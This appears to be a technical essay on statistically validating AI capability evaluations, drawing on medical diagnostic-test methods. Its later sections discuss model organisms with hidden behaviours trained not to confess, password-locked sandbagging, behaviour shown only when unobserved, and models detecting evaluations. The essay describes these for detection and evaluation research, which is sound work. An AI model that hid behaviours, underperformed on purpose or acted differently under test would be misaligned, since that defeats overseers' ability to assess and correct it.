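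Compared with operating on everyone, ADNEX misses 20 cancers and spares 296 women an unnecessary operation. A 10% threshold treats finding one cancer as worth nine unnecessary operations, so sparing those 296 women is worth about 33 cancers found. The net gain is therefore equivalent to finding about 13 more cancers among 894 women. This gain is small despite the model's AUROC of 0.91 because about half the women had cancer, so operating on all of them was already a good policy at that threshold.

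Net benefit also corrects a flaw in accuracy, which weights missed cancers and unnecessary operations equally. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The new probabilities were higher, so about 13 more women with cancer crossed the threshold, along with about 105 more without it. At that threshold, finding one cancer is worth nine unnecessary operations. The 13 cancers are therefore worth 117 unnecessary operations, more than the 105 added, and net benefit rises slightly, from 0.443 to 0.444.

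*Expected cost* adds up the errors directly:

$$\text{EC}=\frac{FN}{n}\,C_{\text{miss}}+\frac{FP}{n}\,C_{\text{alarm}}$$

With costs of 9 and 1, ADNEX at the 10% cut-off has an expected cost of (20 × 9 + 164)/894 = 0.38. At any given cut-off, expected cost equals $C_{\text{miss}}$ times the gap between prevalence and net benefit, so the two measures rank tests the same way. But analysts calculate net benefit at the threshold probability that the costs imply, whereas for expected cost they look for the cut-off with the lowest total. For ADNEX that cut-off was 6%, with an expected cost of 0.355. After recalibration it moved to 15%, and the cost stayed the same. The lowest expected cost therefore shows what a test could achieve with a well-chosen cut-off, while net benefit shows what users get if they act on the test's probabilities without adjusting them.

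Both measures should be calculated with the proportions of cases and controls in the population where the developer will use the test. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* makes this point about studies that sample cases and controls separately. For such samples, an analyst can replace $TP/n$ with sensitivity times the assumed prevalence, and $FP/n$ with the false-positive rate times the assumed share of controls. Skipping this step can reverse the conclusion. With a 50% threshold, test B has a net benefit of 0.245 on a collection that is half cases, but −0.351 in a population that is 10% cases.

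### Decision curves

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, wanted a method that took account of consequences but needed only the data on which researchers test a model. Analysts who use it do not settle on one threshold. They plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, together with the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. This table gives points on the decision curves of the three pass-or-fail tests at 10% prevalence. The running test has sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, A has 0.50 and 0.99, and B has 0.99 and 0.50:

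| Threshold probability | Flag every model | Running test | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.082 | 0.076 | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.071 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.060 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 20% | −0.125 | 0.035 | 0.048 | −0.014 |
| 50% | −0.800 | −0.100 | 0.041 | −0.351 |

A and B have the same AUROC, but they are useful at different thresholds. With a 2% threshold, B is the only test of the three that improves on putting the safeguard on every model. Out of 1,000 models, it clears 450 controls and one case. This is an improvement because a 2% threshold treats one missed case as being as bad as 49 unnecessary safeguards. Test A clears 50 of the 100 cases, which is far too many at this threshold. With a 50% threshold, A is the only useful test. B would add 450 unnecessary safeguards to protect 99 cases, so the developer would be better off using no test and no safeguards.

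A pass-or-fail test can help only when the threshold probability lies between the probability after a negative result and the probability after a positive one. Otherwise both results lead to the same decision. That range is 0.2% to 18% for B, 2.7% to 31% for the running test, and 5.3% to 85% for A. Where the ranges overlap, B is best up to a threshold of about 7% and A is best above about 15%. The running test is best only between those thresholds, although it has the highest AUROC of the three.

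A and B tie at 10% because the threshold there equals the prevalence. Net benefit then reduces to prevalence times the *Youden index*, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. For pass-or-fail tests, AUROC depends only on that index. AUROC therefore ranks such tests correctly for a developer whose threshold equals the prevalence, but may rank them incorrectly for developers with other thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues advise against choosing cut-offs by the Youden index because it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important.

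Some of the negative net benefits come from acting on a test that the developer should ignore. At a 50% threshold, a developer who knows that only 31% of the running test's positives are cases would ignore them and have a net benefit of 0. A developer who hasn't corrected for prevalence, and still believes the figure is 80%, would act on them and have a net benefit of −0.10, so the calibration error makes a test that is useless at this threshold harmful.

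Graded scores allow each developer to choose a different cut-off. If the running example's scores follow the two bell curves, the best cut-off for a 2% threshold gives a net benefit of 0.086, and the best one for a 50% threshold gives 0.018. Both are better than having no test. But B does better at the 2% threshold, with 0.090, and A does better at the 50% threshold, with 0.041, although A and B each have an AUROC of 0.745 and the graded scores have 0.88.

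Rousson and Zumbrunn used records of 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of heart disease in the United States, to show the effect of fixing the cut-off. They predicted death from coronary disease within 30 years using a formula with six factors, including age and blood pressure. The formula had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one at thresholds from about 15% to 50%. They then reduced its output to a yes or no at the cut-off with the best Youden index, a predicted risk of 30.6%. The net benefit of this yes-or-no version quickly fell below that of treating everyone or no one as the threshold moved away from 30.6%.

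### When one test is better for everyone

Some comparisons between tests do not depend on how bad each kind of error is. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one experiment more informative than another if, for every decision, any expected loss attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. With two hypotheses, such as "case" and "control", one test is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever their prior probability and the losses they assign to errors, exactly when its ROC curve is nowhere below the other's.

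The curves in this statement include points reached by randomising between cut-offs. Tossing a coin to choose between two cut-offs gives error rates halfway between those of the two, so straight lines replace any inward dips in the curve. *Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures* (2018) states the condition as one region of achievable error rates containing the other. *The Disagreement Dividend* (2023) gives a version from a textbook by Blackwell and Girshick, in which the better test is at least as sensitive at every false-positive rate.

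The geometry explains why this works for a choice between two actions. Each developer's net benefit depends on sensitivity and the false-positive rate in a fixed proportion, so points of equal net benefit form a straight line on the ROC plot. Rousson and Zumbrunn give its slope:

$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

At 10% prevalence, the slope is 0.18 for a 2% threshold and 9 for a 50% threshold. The developer's best cut-off is where the highest line with that slope touches the curve. If one test's curve is never below the other's, that test is at least as good at every slope. If the curves cross, which test is better varies with the slope, so the choice depends on prevalence and how harmful each type of error is.

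By Blackwell's other condition, the first test is more informative exactly when someone who has only its results could imitate the second test by adding randomness, without knowing which models are cases. For example, reversing one in five of the running test's results at random produces a new test with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a false-positive rate of 0.32. No developer could gain from having these results instead of the originals, because anyone with the originals can do the reversing. Reducing a graded score to pass or fail degrades it in the same sense, so the pass-or-fail version is never better for any user than the full score.

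In 1951 Blackwell proved that the two conditions are equivalent for two hypotheses and left the general case open. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the theorem without that restriction and credits it to his papers of 1951 and 1953. The 1951 paper also shows that the more informative of two tests remains more informative after a user combines each with the same third test, provided the third test's errors are independent of theirs.

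Few pairs of real tests are likely to meet this condition. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) calls it demanding, especially when each test gives only one result. The paper shows that two tests whose curves cross can become comparable when users see many independent results from each. For that to happen, the better test must have the higher value on every member of a family of divergences, in both directions. The family includes the values of Λ among cases and among controls from the section on bits. Test A has the higher value among cases and test B has the higher value among controls, so no number of independent repetitions would make either test better for everyone.

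### Reading the laboratories' decisions

OpenAI applied its High cyber safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without definitive evidence that the model had High cyber capability, because it could not rule that capability out (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). This looks like a decision with a low threshold probability. That is an interpretation, since OpenAI gives neither a probability nor a ratio of the harm from a missed case to the harm from a false alarm. If the company had thought High capability 20% likely, for instance, its decision would imply that it considered a missed case at least four times as bad as a false alarm.

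Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would cover any model with a nonzero probability of High capability. OpenAI narrows it by setting "canary thresholds" on three evaluations. These test whether a model can exploit vulnerabilities, do so consistently, and carry out an attack from start to finish on an emulated network. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability, because none includes a hardened and actively defended target. Earlier models had each failed at least one, and OpenAI used this along with other evidence to judge that they did not have High capability.

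A set of tests that every case passes and some controls also pass resembles test B, which suits a developer with a low threshold. The set works only if every case does pass. Barnett and Thiergart argue that failure is weak evidence of inability, which suggests that some cases might fail. Requiring a pass on all three tests also makes a miss more likely than using any one of them alone. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes, which reduces one source of misses.

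The margin was also small on at least one of the three. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High on operational consistency, which OpenAI measures with CVE-Bench. It scored 87% on that benchmark, and the new model scored 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the gap is about three attempts out of 102. A difference this small should hardly change anyone's probability estimate, but it can move a model across a cut-off.

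A low threshold could be reasonable here partly because a false alarm does relatively little harm. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the safeguards include training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and sending high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, and the company expected this to affect a very small portion of use. If GPT-5.3-Codex was in fact a control, some legitimate security researchers got a weaker model for some requests, which is a much smaller loss than withholding the model altogether.

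A developer may treat a model as a case without believing that it is one, and public statements can obscure the difference. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, but also reports the company's statement that it lacked definitive evidence that it had. A later researcher who used Altman's words as the reference standard would count the model as a case, and error rates calculated from that label would partly measure OpenAI's caution.

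With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI paused some internal work while it could not yet rule out Critical capability, and declared the Critical threshold met only after further tests. One way to understand this is that each action has its own threshold probability. Pausing some projects for a few weeks does little harm and is reversible, so a modest probability can justify it, whereas a lasting restriction on a finished model has greater downsides and needs stronger evidence. OpenAI has not described its reasoning this way. Anthropic's decisions about biological capability are even harder to interpret because, as thezvi complained, the company has not said what result would have been enough.

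### When people disagree about the costs

All of this requires a ratio that states how much worse it is to leave a dangerous model unprotected than to safeguard a model unnecessarily. There is no agreed figure for the harm from an unprotected model that can break into hardened systems, and estimates could differ by factors of a thousand. Anyone who thinks that capability evaluations should influence decisions has accepted that the ratio is finite. Some people would say that no number of unnecessary safeguards is as bad as one catastrophe, but that view implies a threshold of zero, at which the right policy is to put every safeguard on every model and no evaluation can improve on it.

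Doctors also disagree about how to weigh false positives against missed cases, and decision curves make that disagreement explicit. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for advanced ovarian surgery from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations per cancer found, and a 40% threshold means accepting up to 1.5. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than either default policy throughout that range, so the clinicians could agree to use it even though they weighed the errors differently. In the table above, developers with thresholds of 2% and 5% could also agree on test B. Developers with thresholds of 2% and 50% could not agree on any of the three tests, but they would know that they disagreed about how to weigh the errors, which more data on the tests would not resolve.

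When prevalence is unknown, an evaluator who publishes a decision curve for an AI capability needs to show it at several prevalences as well as over a range of thresholds, because the better test can depend on both. Test A has a higher net benefit than B exactly when the threshold is above the prevalence. A developer with a 2% threshold should therefore choose B at 10% prevalence but A at 1% prevalence. At 1%, even a positive result on B raises the probability only to 1.96%, just short of the threshold.

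The range also leaves open whose threshold should count. Rousson and Zumbrunn note that thresholds are subjective and vary between clinicians and between patients. In medicine, though, the patient bears most of the consequences of both errors. With a capability evaluation, the developer bears the lost sales and delays from unnecessary safeguards, while much of the harm from a missed case would fall on other people. The developer's threshold is therefore likely to be higher than the public's, and an evaluation that improves decisions when judged by the developer's threshold may make them worse when judged by the public's.

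## Choosing the cases and controls, and how many are needed

Sensitivity, AUROC and net benefit depend on both the test and the models used to evaluate it. The same test can give very different figures with different cases and controls.

Suppose an evaluation has a cut-off of 0, and four groups of models have bell-curve scores with a standard deviation of 1. Weak controls, such as small models that come nowhere near the capability, average −2. Near misses average −0.5, borderline cases 0.5 and strong cases 2. The evaluation then performs as follows on three different samples:

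| Sample | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Likelihood ratio of a positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cases and weak controls | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 43 |
| Equal shares of all four groups | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 5.0 |
| Borderline cases and near misses | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 2.2 |

An evaluator who used only strong cases and weak controls would conclude that a positive result raises a 10% prior probability to 83%. If the models the developer is unsure about are all borderline cases or near misses, a positive result raises that probability to only 20%.

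### Spectrum bias in medicine

In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) explained why many medical tests that looked promising at first turned out to be worthless. They argued that researchers in the early studies had tried the tests on too narrow a range of people with and without the disease, and had let the test result and the diagnosis influence each other. Their examples were a blood marker for cancer (carcinoembryonic antigen) and a test for bacterial infection (nitro-blue tetrazolium).

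The first fault is now called *spectrum bias*, though *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* notes that the 1978 paper does not use the term. It usually arises when researchers recruit patients and healthy people separately. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, the patients then tend to be the sickest, which inflates sensitivity, and the controls tend to be the healthiest, which inflates specificity.

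Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated the size of the effect from 184 studies of 218 tests. They used the *diagnostic odds ratio*, which is the likelihood ratio of a positive result divided by the likelihood ratio of a negative result. For the running test, it is 4 divided by 1/4, or 16. Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group reported diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical populations (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

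An exaggeration of that size would raise the running example's diagnostic odds ratio from 16 to 48. If sensitivity and specificity stayed equal, both would appear to be 0.87, and users would believe that a positive result raises a 10% prior to 43% rather than the true 31%.

The direction of this bias is better established than its size. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) gives an even larger ratio of 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are compatible with no exaggeration. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* reports consistent evidence that separate recruitment and disease severity both affect the results. Across all the sources of bias it covers, the effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity.

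A difference in sensitivity or false-positive rate between groups does not always mislead the user. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, studied the cervical smear test in 1,781 women. They reserve the word "bias" for differences that also change the likelihood ratios, and by that definition the effect of a woman's age was not a bias. For example, if sensitivity is 0.6 in one group and 0.8 in another, and the false-positive rates are 0.15 and 0.20, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4 in both groups. But a negative result is stronger evidence in the second group, so an evaluator should check both ratios.

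Spectrum bias is an obvious danger for AI evaluations, because old and small models are convenient controls and the newest frontier model is a convenient case. Developers rarely need help classifying these models, but they do need it for one like GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored barely higher on one cyber benchmark than a predecessor that had fallen short of OpenAI's High threshold.

A better procedure is to list all the models that would face the decision and draw both cases and controls from that list. If the list has too few cases, the evaluator can add cases from elsewhere and correct the probabilities for prevalence, but should still report results for borderline models separately.

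### Errors in the reference standard

In *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Kohn, Carpenter and Newman sort the common biases in studies of medical tests into five types. One is spectrum bias, and the other four involve the reference standard.

The simplest is an *imperfect gold standard*, a reference that misclassifies some of the cases and controls. Among the 1,000 models with 100 cases, a reference that correctly labels 90% of the true cases but also labels 5% of the true controls as cases would label 135 models as cases, of which 90 are real. If its errors are independent of the running test's errors, the test flags 72 of the real cases and 9 of the 45 mislabelled controls. The test's apparent sensitivity is then 81/135, or 60%, although its true sensitivity is 80%. Its apparent specificity hardly changes.

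Even a perfect evaluation would have an apparent sensitivity of 67% here, because it would correctly identify the 45 controls that the reference standard had mislabelled as cases. Any evaluation that improves on its reference standard will therefore seem less accurate than it is.

Errors shared by the test and the reference standard make the test look more accurate than it is. In *incorporation bias*, the test result counts towards the diagnosis, which guarantees some agreement between the two. OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical cyber capability after seeing its ExploitBench score, among other evidence. Anyone who used that declaration as the reference standard for ExploitBench would partly be comparing the benchmark with itself. Knowing the test result can also sway whoever interprets the reference standard. In medicine, Lijmer and colleagues found that this multiplied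 the diagnostic odds ratio by about 1.3.

*Partial verification bias* arises when only some models get the full examination. Developers naturally send high scorers to an expensive red team, as doctors order further tests for patients with worrying results. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* calls this selective testing good clinical practice but a bad starting point for research. Suppose the red team examines all 260 models that tested positive and a random tenth of the 740 that tested negative. It finds 80 cases and 180 controls among the positives, and 2 cases and 72 controls among the negatives. Sensitivity then appears to be 98% (80/82) and specificity 29% (72/252).

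Multiplying both counts among the negatives by ten corrects the bias, provided the tenth was a random sample. But the corrected sensitivity of 80% then depends on only two models. One more would lower it to about 73%, and one fewer would raise it to about 89%.

*Differential verification bias* arises when positives and negatives get different reference tests. With AI models, for example, high scorers might go to a red team while low scorers get a quick transcript review. Medical studies with this fault reported diagnostic odds ratios about 2.2 times as high as studies that used the same reference test for everyone.

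### What a real-world reference standard costs

For biological capabilities, the most direct reference standard is a trial in which people attempt the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-participant trial mentioned in the first section. The team randomly assigned novices with minimal laboratory experience to work with or without AI models on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They registered their analysis plan in advance, kept the investigators blind to who was in which group, and had independent judges decide who had succeeded. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare and mostly had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short periods.

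Even so, a trial of this size gives an imprecise answer. If each group has 76 people and half of each group succeeds at a task, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups is about 16 percentage points either way. Differences in rare outcomes are even harder to detect. If 5% of novices could finish a whole sequence of tasks without AI and AI doubled that to 10%, there would be on average about four successes in one group and eight in the other, and the difference would be statistically significant only about a fifth of the time. A result of "no significant effect" therefore isn't enough to label a model a control.

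Each trial also yields very few labels. Classifying 20 models separately, with 76 people per model and one shared comparison group, would take about 1,600 participants, and the labels would still contain many errors. They would also arrive late, since the paper on these mid-2025 models did not appear until February 2026.

### When models outgrow the test

A validation can also become outdated because the population of models changes. According to Anthropic, evaluations become obsolete because of contamination or because models improve so much that the test no longer measures what its designers intended.

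FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) says that the update fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which shows that a reference standard such as an answer key can contain errors.

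When models solve 5% of problems on average, most of them score zero, one or two on a benchmark of 50, so the benchmark can hardly rank them. Ranking is also hard when models solve nearly all the problems. Suppose one model's odds of solving any given problem are about three times another's. If the two solve 64% and 36% of problems on average, the stronger one has a 0.996 probability of scoring higher on a set of 43, counting ties as half. If they solve 99% and 97%, their odds still differ by a factor of about three, but the probability falls to 0.73, and they tie 29% of the time.

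A saturated benchmark may still separate old models from new ones, so an AUROC computed on several years of models would stay high. This is spectrum bias again, because old models are easy to tell apart from new ones. Cut-offs also go out of date. If general progress raises the scores of models that still lack a dangerous capability, a cut-off chosen on controls from 2025 will produce more false positives in 2026. An evaluator therefore has to recheck the error rates on recent models and replace problems that all of them solve.

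### Cases made to order

Known cases are scarce, but researchers can make their own. A *model organism* is a model that they train or prompt to have a known property, so they can see whether a test detects it.

In December 2025, Anthropic used model organisms to validate Bloom, a tool that tests an AI model for a behaviour that a researcher describes. AI agents invent scenarios and play the user, and a judge model scores each conversation for how strongly the behaviour appears. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, explain that they had no ground truth for production models because nobody generally knows how common a behaviour is in them. They instead wrote ten system prompts (standing instructions to a model), each giving a Claude model one quirk, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects. They ran 50 conversations with each prompted model and 50 with the same model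 without the prompt, and did this three times. The agents that ran and judged the conversations could not see the quirk's system prompt, which kept the reference standard separate from the test.

Bloom separated the prompted model from the production model on nine of the ten quirks. For defending objects, the share of conversations that scored at least 7 out of 10 was near zero without the prompt and about 70% with it. Bloom did not separate the two models on self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the production model promoted itself about as often as the prompted one, so it could not serve as a control for that quirk.

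That explanation is plausible, but the researchers reviewed those transcripts after seeing the result. The comparison would be fairer if they had searched equally hard for mislabelled controls among the nine successes. Ten quirks are also a small sample. If they were drawn at random from all possible quirks, the 95% confidence interval for Bloom's success rate would run from about 60% to 98%.

Bloom's result is about what a model tends to do, not what it is capable of doing. A system prompt can make a model flatter its users, but it cannot make the model find a security flaw that is beyond its ability. Prompted cases are also likely to show the behaviour strongly, because the model is following explicit instructions. A model that picked up a quirk in training might show it rarely, only in certain situations, or only when nobody seems to be watching. The experiment does not show whether Bloom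 would detect such a model.

Some of the separation also depended on Bloom's settings. For a quirk in which the model becomes steadily more peppy, the average scores differed by only about 1 point when GPT-5 ran the conversations, compared with about 6 points when other models did. The choice of judge also matters. On 40 transcripts that people had scored, Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, compared with 0.23 for the weakest of 11 judges. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude models, which probably helped Opus 4.1.

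Researchers can make model organisms for capabilities, but it is hard to be sure that the controls lack the capability. Researchers can train a capable model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, or try to make it unlearn a skill. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, cite earlier work in which a small amount of further training restored the hidden or supposedly unlearned skills. A model made to look like a control may therefore still have the skill, which would make it a case.

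### Checking whether the cases are cases

Training a quirk into a model doesn't guarantee that the model will show it. In November 2026, Kane and colleagues checked whether the models in AuditBench showed theirs. AuditBench is a public suite of models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours and then trained not to confess to them. Kane and colleagues set two criteria in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than 50% of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than Qwen3-14B, the model it was made from, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points.

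Seven of the 13 models met both criteria. The six that failed included models trained to flatter users, defer to users' mistakes and promote themselves. The check covered only the versions based on Qwen3-14B, and AuditBench's core results came from versions based on Llama, so the failures do not discredit the whole suite. But an unchecked suite could still distort a validation. If the six models hardly show their behaviours, a perfect detector tried on all 13 would appear to miss nearly half of the cases.

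Kane and colleagues then used the seven clear cases to test their own detection method. They train a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour and observe how quickly the model learns it, expecting a model with a hidden tendency to learn faster. The method distinguished all seven models from Qwen3-14B, but with so few cases the true rate of misses could still be as high as 35% (a one-sided 95% limit). The screening had also removed the doubtful cases, so the result is little evidence of how well the method detects weaker ones. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the method's error rates.

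Another limitation is that all seven comparisons used the same control, a model that had not been through the extra training the others had. The method could partly be detecting that training. In a separate experiment with five organisms of their own, Kane and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing each organism with a control trained on the same user requests but with good responses. The method separated those pairs as well, which makes it less likely that extra training explains the results.

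### Whether training damages model organisms

Training a model organism may also harm the model in ways unrelated to the intended behaviour. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 models from the Pando suite, each trained to follow a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models kept an average of 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality, but their written reasoning got only 46.7% of the possible score for resembling the original's. Retraining the models on pairs of better and worse answers significantly improved both figures.

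The damage also affected how well some of Wang and colleagues' tools worked, including the logit lens, which translates a model's internal activations into the words they point towards. The logit lens became better at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most after retraining. In a second suite of 19 organisms, the tool's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge. Those 19 models share only three quirks, so the correlation is less certain than one would expect from 19 models.

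In these suites, damage to the models made the logit lens look worse than it would on an intact model. Other side effects make detection too easy. For example, narrow training can leave traces in a model's activations that reveal the behaviour even on unrelated text, and these traces might be absent from a model that acquired the behaviour naturally. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that results on model organisms are biased in a known direction.

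Defenders of existing model organisms think the damage is less serious. They reply that most of these models still perform about as well as before when used as assistants, and that overly conspicuous quirks are a problem mainly for people who want to stress-test audits. They also attribute some faults to particular choices, such as training a reasoning model on examples without reasoning. The two sides are partly talking about different uses. A general loss of ability is clearly a problem for validating a capability evaluation, since the evaluation might detect that loss instead of the property of interest.

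Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the trained model's weights with those of the original:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

With $q=1$ the model has the full behaviour and all the damage, and with $q=0$ it has neither. They look for a value in between that keeps the behaviour and loses most of the damage. The formula could also help with spectrum bias, because lower values of $q$ should give weaker cases. An evaluator could then report how weak the behaviour can become before the test misses it.

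### The standard error of AUROC

Even with well-chosen cases and controls, a small sample gives an imprecise AUROC. Hanley and McNeil (1982) derived a standard error that needs only the AUROC itself, $A$, and the numbers of cases and controls, $n_1$ and $n_0$:

$$\text{SE}(A)=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two randomly chosen cases both outscore the same control, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one case outscores two randomly chosen controls. Hanley and McNeil approximate them by

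$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

For an AUROC of 0.80, $Q_1$ is 0.667, $Q_2$ is 0.711 and $A^2$ is 0.64. With 10 cases and 10 controls, the numerator is 0.16 + 9 × 0.027 + 9 × 0.071 = 1.04. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.10. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 (not much better than guessing) to 1.00 (perfect separation).

Ten cases and ten controls make 100 pairs. If the pairs were independent, only the first term would remain, and the standard error would be 0.04. But each model appears in ten pairs, so one unusually high-scoring control spoils several pairs at once. The terms with $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ account for this overlap. Here is the standard error for the same AUROC with other sample sizes:

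| Cases | Controls | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.66 to 0.94 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.71 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

Adding 90 controls to the smallest sample hardly reduces the standard error, because the sample still has only ten cases. Even with unlimited controls, the standard error would stay above 0.08. When cases are scarce, as they are for dangerous capabilities, finding ten more helps more than adding any number of controls.

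Comparing two evaluations takes even larger samples. An evaluator would need about 540 cases and 540 controls for each evaluation to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.85 on separate sets of models. Running both evaluations on the same models usually lowers that number, because a model that is hard to classify tends to affect both results.

The formula is unreliable for very small samples and very high AUROCs. If every case outscores every control, it gives a standard error of zero, however few models there are. With three cases and three controls, random scores produce a perfect ranking one time in 20.

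### Why 37 models are not 37 independent observations

The Hanley–McNeil formula also assumes that the models are independent, but models in the same family are not. They usually share training data, design choices and fine-tuning methods, so if one does better or worse on the test than its true capability would suggest, the others are likely to as well.

A standard rule from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If $n$ models come in families of $m$, and errors within a family have a correlation of $\rho$, the sample is worth about as much as

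$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With 37 models in seven families and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 12.

Those numbers of models and families come from *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The cases and controls in this study were 500 conversations, and 37 open-weight models judged whether each one came from an evaluation or from real use. The best model, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

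The 37 entries include some models twice. The study counts each size of Qwen3 once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, although both versions have the same weights. Their AUROCs differed by less than 0.015 at every size (0.701 and 0.714 at 14 billion parameters), so the second version of each adds almost no evidence about models in general.

Nayan and colleagues used a *bootstrap* to find out which models did better than chance. They repeatedly drew new samples from their conversations, with some conversations appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated each model's AUROC. By this test, 24 of the 37 models did better than chance.

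Resampling conversations shows how much a model's AUROC might have varied with other conversations of the same kind. Every resample uses the same 37 models, so the procedure doesn't measure how well a new model would do. Adding thousands of conversations would make the AUROC of each existing model very precise, but the results still wouldn't extend to new models. Bloom's error bars have the same limitation because they come from repeating the test three times on the same models.

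How precisely evaluators can answer the question about new models depends on the number of independent models. Of the 37 models, 24 (65%) do better than chance. If the 37 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such models that do better than chance would be about 49% to 80%. If they carry only as much information as 12 independent models, the interval is about 38% to 92%. Evaluators can estimate this uncertainty by resampling whole families, or by leaving out one family at a time and checking whether the conclusion holds for the omitted family. Both methods are crude with only seven families.

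Resampling the conversations also does not account for new kinds of conversation. Gemma2-9B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.676 on the original 500 conversations, with a Hanley–McNeil interval of about 0.63 to 0.72 if half of them came from evaluations. Nayan and colleagues then used 5,733 prompts in which evaluations and ordinary use each included both benchmark-style and casual wording. The model's AUROC fell to 0.508, far below that interval. It had mostly been recognising benchmark formatting, which was more common in evaluations in the first collection. A larger sample of the same kinds of conversation would have narrowed the interval without correcting the misleading estimate.

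## What it means to add information to a baseline

An AUROC, even a precise one from well-chosen models, measures how well an evaluation separates cases from controls when used alone. In practice, the developer already has a *baseline battery*, the evaluations and background facts available before running the new evaluation. The *added value* of a new evaluation is the information its result provides about case status beyond what the baseline battery already provides.

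For a single model with baseline result $b$ and new result $n$, the measure of added value is a conditional likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(n\mid\text{case},b)}{P(n\mid\text{control},b)}$$

The developer multiplies the odds given the baseline result by this ratio. For the pair of tests in the first section, the ratio for a second positive was 4 when the tests' errors were independent and 1 when both tests flagged the same models.

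A test can perform about equally well in two places but add much more to the baseline in one of them. Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, studied a blood test for latent tuberculosis among health workers in India and Portugal. The baseline was the older skin test, which gives false positives in people who had the BCG vaccine after infancy, and most of the Portuguese workers had. The skin test's estimated specificity was 0.98 in India and 0.46 in Portugal. The blood test's was 0.98 in both countries, and its sensitivity was, if anything, slightly lower in Portugal. Using the better test combination in each country raised the share of workers classified correctly from 85% to 94% in India and from 61% to 82% in Portugal.

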